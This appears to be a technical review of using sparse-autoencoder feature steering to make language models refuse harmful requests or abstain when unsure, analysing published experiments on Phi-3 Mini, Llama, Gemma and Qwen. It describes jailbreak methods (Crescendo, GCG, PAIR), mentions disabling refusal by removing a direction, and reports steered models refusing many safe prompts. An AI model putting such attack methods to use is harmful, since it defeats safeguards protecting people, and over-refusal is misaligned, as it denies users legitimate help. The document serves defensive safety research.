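# Can Adding Sparse-Autoencoder Features to a Language Model Make It Abstain Reliably?

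## What is added to the model and what would count as success

A language model abstains when it gives no substantive answer. It may decline because the request looks harmful, or it may reply that it does not know. Developers want models to do both, but only when appropriate. A model that makes up a birthplace for an obscure basketball player is unhelpful, and so is one that replies "I don't know" when asked for the capital of France. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. No* that the usual training and evaluation pipelines reward answering, so models often commit to an answer when the evidence supports none.

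Activation steering can change such behaviour without retraining. A researcher adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and observes how the text changes. One source of candidate vectors is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Many of these features match something a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. If a model also has a feature for refusal or for unfamiliar names, adding its vector might make the model abstain on demand.

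Experiments on abstention mostly use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, giving outsiders access to the activations. These models, which include Google's Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, are small by current standards. The studies differ in what they add to the model and what they count as success, and whether the method works reliably on these models depends on both.

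### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token. Each layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; it is just a sum:

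h after layer ℓ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

A researcher can add a vector to the residual stream at layer 9, just as the layer adds its own output, and all later layers receive the sum. The vector stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. This may well happen, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads write back the negative of what they read from the stream.

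The effect of adding a vector also depends on the token positions where it is added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the standard account, in which the feed-forward part of a layer (the MLP) works on each position separately, while the attention heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones. A vector added at the last token of a name can therefore influence the start of the answer only through attention. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, steer that last token and the tokens that close the user's instruction. Hasanov and colleagues steer the whole prompt but not the generated tokens, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, intervene on every token. These are rather different interventions, though each could be described as "adding a feature".

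### What the autoencoder supplies

Work on SAEs assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. It also assumes that the model fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. If both assumptions hold, an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions, and the problem is to identify them.

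The encoder half of the SAE computes an activation for each feature j in the dictionary:

a_j(h) = ReLU(w_j · h + b_j)

Here w_j is a learned encoder vector, b_j a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder half then rebuilds the original vector from whatever is active:

ĥ = b_dec + a_1(h) d_1 + a_2(h) d_2 + … + a_F(h) d_F

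The vector d_j is the decoder direction of feature j, F is the size of the dictionary, and b_dec is a constant. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping few features active at once. To limit how many features are active, Templeton and colleagues penalise the total activation. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only the 32 largest activations out of 24,576. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which Ferrando and colleagues use, set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

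The reconstruction is approximate. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes.

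Each feature has an encoder vector w_j, which detects the feature, and a decoder direction d_j, which is what the feature contributes when it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen argue for treating the decoder direction as the feature's real representation, because a good detector may also respond to things other than the signal of interest. Steering accordingly uses d_j. But researchers usually choose the feature by looking at when it activates, and O'Brien and colleagues note that descriptions based on activations can fail to predict the effect of turning the feature up.

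Researchers usually attach the SAE somewhere in the middle of the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream there partly because it is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, which saves compute, and partly because they reasoned that the middle would hold abstract features. Ferrando and colleagues have direct evidence for one kind of feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separate familiar from unfamiliar names improve layer by layer until about layer 9 and then level off. A middle layer is a plausible choice because the early attention heads are still gathering the pieces of a name into its last token, and a vector added near the end can affect only the few layers that remain.

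Using a middle layer is customary but not required. O'Brien and colleagues steer Phi-3 Mini after its sixth layer because the SAE reached a far lower training loss there. That loss concerns reconstruction and has no obvious bearing on refusal. Hasanov and colleagues studied LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They found that the signal separating abstaining from answering was concentrated in the later layers, with the sharpest separation at layer 24.

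### Adding and clamping

Suppose a researcher wants feature j to stand α higher than it does. Only one term of the decoder's sum changes, and the sum moves by α times d_j. Raising a feature is thus the same operation as adding its decoder direction to the stream:

h' = h + αd

The model's weights do not change. The same formula also works without an SAE if d is a dense direction, which researchers usually compute as the difference between the average activations on two classes of prompt. The two methods differ only in where d comes from.

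Many studies clamp the feature instead, setting its activation to a fixed value c. O'Brien and colleagues write the procedure out. They encode h, overwrite the activation of feature j with c, decode, and add back the reconstruction error h − ĥ, so that whatever the SAE missed still reaches the next layer. The edited reconstruction differs from the ordinary one in a single term, which has c where a_j(h) used to be. Hence:

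h' = ĥ + (c − a_j(h)) d_j + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − a_j(h)) d_j

Clamping is therefore additive steering by an amount that depends on the input. If a feature is clamped to 12, the clamp adds 12 units of d_j when the feature's activation is 0 and 7 units when it is 5. When the activation is 15, the clamp subtracts 3 units, so a clamp meant to amplify the feature weakens it.

If a study leaves out the error term, the model runs on the reconstruction alone, and any change in behaviour reflects both the steering and the information lost in reconstruction. O'Brien and colleagues describe the term as optional in principle but include it in their experiments.

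Clamping a feature is awkward for abstention. If the feature really tracks missing knowledge, it is inactive on questions the model can answer, so the clamp adds the most on those questions. Afterwards the feature has the same value on every input and carries no information about which questions the model should answer. Any remaining ability to tell them apart has to come from the rest of the stream. Adding a constant at least preserves the original gap between inputs. Hasanov and colleagues go further in that direction with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that they compute from the abstention features' own activations and multiply into the steering vector. Their intervention is strong where those features are already active and weak where they are not, roughly the opposite of a clamp.

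### How strong is strong?

The coefficient α means little without the length of h. O'Brien and colleagues clamp at 10 and 12 in Phi-3 Mini, while Ferrando and colleagues use coefficients of 400 to 550 in Gemma 2, about twice the norm (length) of the residual stream at the layers used. These raw numbers are not directly comparable because they come from different models and SAEs.

Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to h and twice as long. If h has length 1, then by Pythagoras the sum has length √(1 + 4) = √5, or about 2.24. The sum points about 63 degrees away from h, since the tangent of the angle is 2.

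Before a layer uses the stream, a normalisation step rescales the layer's copy of the vector to a standard length. This matters for a strong intervention because it shrinks the original content. Here the new component is twice as large as the original content, so the layer divides everything by 2.24, which leaves the original content at about 45 per cent of its usual size. Accounts of the residual stream often set this step aside. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise treats the stream as purely additive as an approximation.

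| Length of the added vector, relative to h | Length of the sum | Angle from h | Size of the original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 27° | 89% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 45° | 71% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 63° | 45% |
| 4 | 4.12 | 76° | 24% |

The intervention preserves the relative proportions of the original content, and in that sense erases nothing. But later layers do not respond in proportion to the reduction in that content's size. For instance, an attention head scores a pair of positions by a product of their two vectors. If both positions are steered, the part of the score that comes from the original content is multiplied by 0.45 twice, which reduces it to about a fifth.

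A real decoder direction will not be exactly perpendicular to h, but a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions very nearly is. So a meaningless vector of the same length dilutes the original content just as much. A strongly steered model might stop giving its usual answers because of this dilution alone, whatever the feature represents. One sensible reference for steering strength is the range of values the feature takes on ordinary inputs without intervention.

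It is unclear how well a strength that works for one feature works for others. In a study of steering for social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a "sweet spot" of strengths that all 29 tested features shared. Jørgensen and Hansen expect features to differ and tune the strength separately for each, trying values from 100 to 575. The two studies use different models and targets, so their positions may not conflict.

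### Four behaviours that look alike

At least four kinds of refusal need to be distinguished. Their similar wording has encouraged people to speak of them as one thing. For example, a model might reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" both to a request for malware and to a question about a player nobody has heard of.

Safety refusal is declining a request because it is harmful. Knowledge abstention is giving no substantive answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question cannot be answered. Ferrando and colleagues call the second "knowledge refusal" and define it by the reason the model gives, such as a lack of information or of database access. Hasanov and colleagues consider safety refusal the closest analogue to the behavior they study, which is triggered by insufficient evidence rather than harm. A direction that makes a model refuse requests for malware may have no effect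 on its response to a question with a false premise. It may also make the model produce the words of a refusal regardless of whether it has the knowledge to answer. A scoring method that searches for stock phrases would count such a refusal as a success.

Hedging differs from abstention because the model still answers but expresses doubt about the answer. A direction that makes a model write "I think" or "possibly" more often leaves it answering just as many questions as before, including those it should have declined. Abstention is all or nothing, so steering a model to abstain does not make it express degrees of doubt.

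Calibrated humility is a property of many answers taken together. A model that states 70 per cent confidence in each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about seventy of them are right. Steering that lowered every stated confidence by 20 points would make the model sound humbler, but it would improve calibration only if the model had been overconfident by about that much, and it would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

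In practice, a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to when it should abstain. Hasanov and colleagues had Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they rejected answers that fell below a threshold chosen on other data. On mathematical questions, this raised correct abstentions by about one and a half points and lowered correct answers by about as much. So success at any one of the four behaviours is at best a reason to test the others.

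### What "reliably" demands

One transcript is enough to show that steering can make a model abstain. To call the method reliable, we should first see the steered model abstain much more often than the unsteered one on questions where abstention is right. With 100 questions and an abstention rate near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a rise from 48% to 53% is weak evidence of an effect.

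Steering also has to be selective, so it must raise abstention where abstaining is right and leave correct answers alone. A study can measure how selective steering is only if it includes questions that the model should answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that the feature that raised refusals of unsafe prompts also raised over-refusal, meaning that the model declined more safe prompts that it should have answered.

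Preserved ability is a separate requirement from selectivity, though the two are easily confused. O'Brien and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and they found no refusals among the failed answers. The steered model was still answering but making more mistakes, so counting only refusals would have missed the damage. To detect such damage, Anthropic's study tracks accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects.

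One simple alternative to SAE steering is a line in the prompt that tells the model to abstain when unsure, which takes almost no effort. Hasanov and colleagues add two further controls. The first is a logit bias, a fixed bonus to the score of the "unanswerable" option, which raises abstention without using the model's internal features. The second is steering with dense directions, which tests whether the SAE contributes anything beyond an ordinary vector. Ferrando and colleagues steer with ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength, which helps address the worry about dilution. If an SAE feature beats random vectors but loses to a sentence in the prompt, we may learn something about the model from it, but it is a poor tool for making the model abstain.

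Finally, the result should transfer to prompts and models that played no part in choosing the feature. Hasanov and colleagues find their features on one collection of questions and test them on others, which does test whether the features transfer. However, they choose a new layer and strength for each benchmark, using separate validation questions. A user with a mixed stream of questions could not do that and would need one setting that worked for all of them.

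### The harmonic mean

A study with both answerable and unanswerable questions yields two accuracies. Let A be the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, and U the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. Hasanov and colleagues combine them in the harmonic mean:

HM = 2AU / (A + U)

The reason for preferring this to the ordinary average is plain from some invented models, each facing 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions.

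| Invented model | A | U | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Never abstains | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Abstains too readily | 20% | 95% | 57.5% | 33.0% |
| Abstains selectively | 70% | 60% | 65% | 64.6% |

A model that always abstains is right about every unanswerable question but answers none of the answerable ones, so U is 100, A is 0, and their ordinary average is 50 per cent. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0 × 100 / (0 + 100) = 0. It is zero whenever A is zero, however high U is, because A multiplies the whole numerator.

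Something close to this happens with real models. When Hasanov and colleagues simply instructed LLaVA to abstain where the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 93.8 per cent of the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, an image question-answering test, and answered 6.1 per cent of the answerable ones correctly. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is about 50 per cent, and the harmonic mean is 11.5 per cent.

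The harmonic mean can give the same score to models that behave differently. A model with 60 per cent on both kinds of question scores 60, and so does a model with 45 per cent on answerable questions and 90 on unanswerable ones. A hospital might well prefer the second model, and a quiz app the first. The score also doesn't show why A is low, since a wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" lower it equally. A study has to count the two separately to distinguish lost ability from over-refusal.

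## Experiments that raise refusal of harmful requests

Safety refusal is convenient to study because researchers already have large collections of prompts labelled safe or unsafe, so they can steer a model and count its refusals on both kinds. O'Brien and colleagues did this in the most detail. They amplified one feature in Phi-3 Mini, which Microsoft had already trained extensively to refuse harmful requests.

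### Finding a feature in one refusal

O'Brien and colleagues asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and it declined. Of the SAE's 24,576 features, 52 were active on at least two tokens of that reply. The researchers clamped each of these features to 12, one at a time, and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set in which many prompts disguise a request as role-play or a hypothetical. A separate model, a version of Mistral 7B, classified each reply as a refusal or not.

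Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused about 58 per cent of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features raised that figure, four of them by less than one percentage point. Training gave every decoder direction the same length, so clamping any of these features to 12 disturbs the residual stream by a similar amount. The increase therefore depends on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model.

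Clamping feature 22373 had the largest effect. The model refused 97 per cent of the unsafe prompts in the sample, but it also refused 65 per cent of the safe ones, up from about 6 per cent. Feature 20528 had the second-largest effect, with refusal rates of 84 per cent on unsafe prompts and 18 per cent on safe ones. The gap between the two rates was about 52 percentage points without steering, 32 with feature 22373 and about 66 with feature 20528. O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 in their main experiments, so their headline results are for a feature that was far from the most selective they found.

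### Refusal rises on safe prompts too

The full evaluation adds XSTest, a set of short prompts whose safe half contains alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" O'Brien and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

They also tried two alternatives to the SAE. One was a system prompt telling the model to be responsible and to refuse users who keep rephrasing a harmful request. The other was attention steering, which makes selected attention heads give more weight to that instruction.

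| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe refused, Wild Guard | Safe refused, Wild Guard | Unsafe refused, XSTest | Safe refused, XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.33% | 6.03% | 90.50% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 96.50% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 98.50% | 71.50% | 56.30% | 69.10% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 92.00% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
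| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 94.00% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 94.00% | 34.40% | 57.51% | 76.88% |

Clamping feature 22373 to 12 made the model refuse nearly all unsafe Wild Guard prompts, but also about two-thirds of the safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues regard 10 as the more balanced setting, though the model still refused four in ten safe prompts at that setting and lost about 10 points on MMLU. The TruthfulQA score fell less, from 65.00 per cent to 60.11 at a clamp of 10 and 53.82 at 12.

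The trade-off looks worse when we consider that unsafe prompts are probably rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe and that refusal rates match those on Wild Guard. Clamping to 12 would then produce about 75 more correct refusals and about 6,100 more mistaken ones, or 81 mistakes for each success. The ratio would probably be better in real traffic, since many of Wild Guard's safe prompts imitate jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), but the imbalance would still be large.

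Both rates would rise if steering simply made the model readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a rough test of this. Suppose that each prompt produces some level of apparent danger in the model, and that the model refuses whenever the level passes a threshold. Suppose also that the levels for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then:

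d′ = z(share of unsafe prompts refused) − z(share of safe prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Lowering the threshold raises both shares but does not change d′. Better discrimination between safe and unsafe prompts raises d′.

For the unsteered model on Wild Guard, z(0.5833) is 0.21 and z(0.0603) is −1.55, so d′ is about 1.8. Clamping feature 22373 at 10 lowers d′ to 1.6, and clamping it at 12 lowers it to 1.3. Feature 20528 leaves d′ at about 1.7, even though it widened the raw gap between the two refusal rates. The system prompt lowers d′ to 1.4, and attention steering lowers it to 1.2. The bell curves are an idealisation, and small differences in d′ mean little. Still, none of these interventions seems to have made Phi-3 Mini better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. They made it refuse more readily, and the stronger ones also made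 it worse at telling the two apart.

### Conversations and optimised attacks

A user can also lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Crescendo automates this with an attacking model, here GPT-4o, which opens with a harmless question about a topic and moves towards the harmful request over at most ten turns. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 100 such conversations on each of five topics. The attack succeeded in 55.92 per cent of conversations on average against the unsteered model, 42.74 per cent with feature 22373 clamped to 10, and 32.58 per cent with it clamped to 12. Clamping to 12 reduced the success rate from 87.63 to 45.45 per cent for the Molotov cocktail topic and from 79.78 to 40.40 per cent for malware.

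The system prompt did slightly better than either clamp, at 29.36 per cent. Its wording suits the test, since it warns the model about users who repeatedly ask for the same thing. Attention steering did worse than no intervention, at 67.70 per cent.

These comparisons are less reliable than the single-turn ones. The paper's appendix uses what seems to be the same system prompt as the baseline for attention steering. Its refusal rates on Wild Guard and XSTest match the main results, but Crescendo's average success rate is 71.2 per cent instead of 29.36. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their Crescendo baselines differ significantly and point to the difficulty of using a language model as judge. This 42-point gap is larger than the average reduction from steering, which was 13 points at a clamp of 10 and 23 points at a clamp of 12. Steering plausibly helps in long conversations, but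 the size of the benefit and its ranking against the system prompt are uncertain.

Steering had a clearer effect on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks. GCG searches for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure". O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 20528 and 22373 together at low values. With both clamped at 4, the success rate of strings optimised against Phi-3 Mini fell from 53.75 to 13.00 per cent, with MMLU down 3 points and GSM8K slightly up. At 6, the success rate fell to 3.25 per cent, with MMLU down 7 points.

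This is the most favourable trade-off in the study, and it has a plausible mechanism. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites evidence that SAE features involved in refusal are less active under jailbreaks, and clamping holds them at a set value whatever the prompt contains. However, O'Brien and colleagues generated the attack strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the clamp could optimise against the steered model instead. O'Brien and colleagues also give no figures for refusal of safe prompts at these low settings with both features clamped.

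An attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language was harder to stop. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), one language model keeps revising a harmful prompt in response to a judge's feedback. PAIR succeeded 91.44 per cent of the time without steering and 82.04 per cent with feature 22373 clamped to 6. Clamping the feature to 12 reduced the rate to about 10 per cent, but it also nearly halved the model's accuracy on MMLU. The comparison with GCG is inexact because the GCG experiment used two features.

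Clamping both features, 20528 and 22373, to 12 was no improvement. Phi-3 Mini then refused 98.81 per cent of unsafe Wild Guard prompts, but also 90.26 per cent of safe ones. MMLU fell to 25.97 per cent, about the score expected from guessing among four options, and GSM8K fell to 8.34 per cent. Later studies have tried other ways of combining features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the decoder directions of several refusal features into a single vector. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selects features by comparing harmful prompts with jailbreak prompts. The argument for using more than one feature is that refusal may not be localised. *REINS* (2026), which strengthens refusal by inhibiting features, assumes that the refusal signal is spread across layers and that editing one feature is too small a change.

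### Where the lost ability goes

Steering with a refusal feature made the model worse at school mathematics. The wrong answers contained no refusals, so over-refusal was not the cause. Accuracy also fell across every broad category of MMLU, including subjects with nothing sensitive in them, and dropped from 81 to 27 per cent on high-school world history. The steered model had partly stopped responding to the content of the questions, since it chose answer C much more often than the others although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

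The SAE's reconstruction errors do not explain the loss either. When the model ran on the reconstruction with no features clamped, it scored 66.46 per cent on MMLU and 85.67 per cent on GSM8K, close to its normal results.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the damage was specific to refusal by amplifying feature 216 in the same way. This feature was also active in the Molotov refusal, but they interpreted it as concerning Western philosophy. The model began to bring philosophy into unrelated answers. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, it attributed the characters to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", and when asked about cancelling a mobile subscription, it discussed Kant. Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases further than when they amplified the refusal feature.

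Loss of ability is therefore not unique to steering with safety features. O'Brien and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the loss to general limitations of feature steering. In their abstract, however, they also suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with the model's general capabilities. The philosophy experiment weakens the case for that explanation, since a feature with no role in safety reduced the model's abilities at least as much. Another possible explanation is that any large vector added at layer 6 disrupts the computation after it, partly by diluting what was already in the residual stream.

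Testing one philosophy feature cannot establish whether the damage to accuracy is specific to certain directions, because that feature might be entangled with general ability too. A better test would add random directions of the same length and measure accuracy on the same benchmarks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes similar controls, steering with random sets of features and with random vectors. For Phi-3 Mini, the search over 52 features suggests that the effect on refusal is specific to certain directions, but there is no comparable evidence that the damage to accuracy is also specific.

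The philosophy feature also shows a weakness in how the experiment counts refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped this feature during their feature search, refusal of unsafe prompts fell to 34 per cent and refusal of safe prompts rose to 30 per cent. Judging by the sample replies, the model seems to have wandered off the subject of those safe prompts rather than declined them. The classifier may have counted some evasive or irrelevant replies as refusals, and it could have done the same with other features.

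O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether they could avoid the damage by multiplying feature 22373's existing activation by a constant instead of setting it to a fixed value. This would leave safe prompts alone if the feature responded only to danger. Multiplying by 100 kept MMLU nearly intact at 67.73 per cent, but refusal of safe XSTest prompts rose from 21.60 to 32.80 per cent while refusal of unsafe ones stayed at 90.50 per cent. The feature evidently also responds to prompts that merely sound dangerous. Multiplying by 500 raised refusal of safe prompts to 74 per cent and cut MMLU to 1.80 per cent, which is so far below the score for guessing that the model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers.

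### The same experiment on Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again using a layer-6 SAE. In their main results, clamping feature 28305 to 2.5 raised refusal of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.81 to 79.97 per cent and refusal of safe ones from 3.07 to 11.85 per cent. MMLU scores fell from 67.95 to 59.09 per cent and GSM8K scores from 78.85 to 60.65 per cent.

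The main table reports that steering raised refusal of safe XSTest prompts from 8.00 to 60.65 per cent, but the higher figure is almost certainly a copying error. The GSM8K score in the same row is also 60.65, and the appendix gives a refusal rate of 8.00 per cent for the same feature at the same clamp, between 6.80 at a clamp of 2 and 9.60 at a clamp of 3. On the corrected figures, steering at this setting did not increase refusal of safe XSTest prompts, and over-refusal rose only on Wild Guard.

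This makes the Llama result noticeably better than the Phi-3 Mini one, though the loss of ability remains. Lower clamps look better still:

| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 28305 | Unsafe refused, Wild Guard | Safe refused, Wild Guard | Safe refused, XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.81% | 3.07% | 8.00% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| Clamp 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 5.60% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
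| Clamp 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 8.00% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| Clamp 3 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 9.60% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| Clamp 4 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 15.20% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

At 1.5, refusal of unsafe prompts rises by 13 points, while the MMLU score drops by about 2 points and the GSM8K score doesn't drop. A developer might well accept that trade-off. Here too, steering seems to have lowered the threshold for refusal without improving discrimination, since d′ on Wild Guard is 2.1 with or without steering.

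However, the usable range of clamp values is narrow. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 increases refusal of unsafe prompts by about 2 points but lowers the GSM8K score from 60.65 to 7.05 per cent. Another Llama feature, 22992, performs worse, with TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores both falling below 1 per cent at a clamp of 4.

### Steering only the prompts a classifier flags

Steering only on unsafe prompts could avoid harming answers to safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues report a test of this on Phi-3 Mini in an appendix. They first used a classifier to label each prompt safe or unsafe. If the prompt was labeled unsafe, they clamped feature 22373 to 12. Otherwise, they ran the model normally, without the SAE.

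The gated model refused 85.90 per cent of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and only 9.10 per cent of safe ones. On XSTest it refused 22.00 per cent of safe prompts, almost the same as the unsteered model. It scored 66.19 per cent on MMLU and 84.69 per cent on GSM8K. The d′ for Wild Guard rose to about 2.4, from 1.8 without steering. This improvement in discrimination comes from the classifier, while the feature pushes the model towards refusal.

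The classifier that gates the steering misses some unsafe prompts, so the refusal rate for unsafe prompts is about 10 points lower than with constant steering. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier also switches off the steering, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier was also the Mistral model that scored refusals on Wild Guard, and its developers had released it alongside that test set, so it may do less well on prompts from elsewhere.

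A more basic problem is that the experiment does not compare steering with using the classifier alone. A developer can return a fixed refusal to any prompt the classifier flags as unsafe, without running the language model. This would block every flagged prompt, including those that the steered model still answers. Steering would have to offer some further benefit, perhaps better judgement where the classifier is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain, but they did not test this.

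Gating has helped in other work too. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) trains a modified SAE and reports that its directions raise refusal of harmful prompts. Applied without a gate, they also produce 13.9 per cent over-refusal on XSTest. A controller that gates on both the prompt and the continuation, combined with a bank of directions, restored selectivity. A gate can also use the model's own features, as Hasanov and colleagues' gate does for unanswerable questions.

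### Can safety and usefulness rise together?

*Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts* (Bhargav and Zhu, 2025) reports that steering one feature at layer 25 of Llama-3 8B improved safety by 18.9 per cent and utility by 11.1 per cent. This seems to contradict the trade-off on Phi-3 Mini, but the two studies have little in common beyond the use of an SAE.

Bhargav and Zhu picked their feature by comparing activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts came from a version of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, written around European Union rules. A language model had written the harmless ones to resemble everyday requests. They scored each of the SAE's 65,536 features by two things, the size of the difference between the groups and the consistency of the difference:

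score = 1.0 × (scaled size of the difference) + 0.5 × (1 − scaled variance)

The harmful and harmless prompts are equal in number but are not necessarily matched by topic or style. A feature that has nothing to do with refusal could therefore score well by detecting something else, such as regulatory language.

The published details of the selection are also not fully consistent. Each scaled quantity is at most 1, so no score can exceed 1.5, but Bhargav and Zhu require a score above 1.7 before they steer with a feature. The feature they selected, 35831, has a listed score of 1.000. They describe it as having both the largest positive difference and the highest consistency, which should give a score of 1.5 under the formula. Anyone repeating the selection would have to guess what they computed.

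Bhargav and Zhu also steered this feature in the opposite direction from O'Brien and colleagues. The feature was more active on harmful prompts, and they suppressed it by adding a negative multiple of its decoder direction. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* describes earlier work that derived a refusal direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and disabled refusal by removing that direction. Suppressing a feature that responds to harm might therefore make a model less safe. A single feature need not behave like the whole average difference, so the result is possible, but it needs an explanation. Bhargav and Zhu suggest that suppression removes harmful patterns, but their formula subtracts the same vector even when the feature is inactive and there is nothing to remove.

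They measured safety with AIR-Bench's default set of 5,694 prompts, and GPT-4o graded each reply as 0, 0.5 or 1. They measured utility with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares the steered model's answers with those of a strong reference model. They scaled both results so that the unsteered model scores 100. A safety score of 118.9 could therefore mean that the raw score rose from 40 to 47.6 per cent, or from 80 to 95.1 per cent.

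The safety score of 118.9 was obtained at a strength of −2.0, and the utility score of 111.1 at a strength reported as 4.0. The claim of simultaneous improvement therefore combines scores from two different settings of the model. A developer has to choose a single strength and would want both scores for it.

Bhargav and Zhu's other features behaved more like those of O'Brien and colleagues. Amplifying feature 9000, which was more active on safe prompts, raised the safety score to 108.8 and cut utility to 83.7. Suppressing feature 43692 raised safety to 109.8 and cut utility to 74.1. Two of the three features with reported results therefore show the familiar trade-off between safety and utility, and the abstract relies on the third, feature 35831, whose suppression raised both scores. Bhargav and Zhu also chose feature 20000 as a control, because it hardly distinguished harmful from harmless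 prompts, but they report no result for it. If suppressing it had also raised both scores, the gain from feature 35831 would be weak evidence about refusal.

Bhargav and Zhu's results conflict with any claim that steering for safety must always reduce usefulness. They do not contradict what O'Brien and colleagues measured, because Bhargav and Zhu did not report accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K, or the refusal rate on safe prompts. A judge might prefer a model's chat replies even if its arithmetic got worse. Suppressing a late-layer feature may also do less damage than amplifying an early-layer one. Testing this would require both operations on one model, with the same benchmarks and a random control.

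### Steering a model to refuse everything

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. As a demonstration, they tried to make the models refuse every request, including harmless ones. They found their features much as O'Brien and colleagues had, from one refusal of a request to hack into a computer. They then added the chosen decoder direction at every token position except the first, at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of Qwen3-4B.

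| Qwen3-4B | Safe refused, XSTest | Unsafe refused, XSTest | Safe refused, Wild Guard | Unsafe refused, Wild Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.2% | 68.5% | 4.4% | 40.5% |
| Refusal feature | 51.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 54.9% |

The refusal feature clearly has an effect. Steering Qwen3-4B with a random feature instead reduced refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5 to 2.3 per cent, so a disturbance of that kind does not by itself produce refusals and may even remove those the model would normally give. The smaller model responded less to its refusal feature: refusal rose from 26.3 to 40.1 per cent on unsafe Wild Guard prompts and from 4.3 to 18.3 per cent on safe ones.

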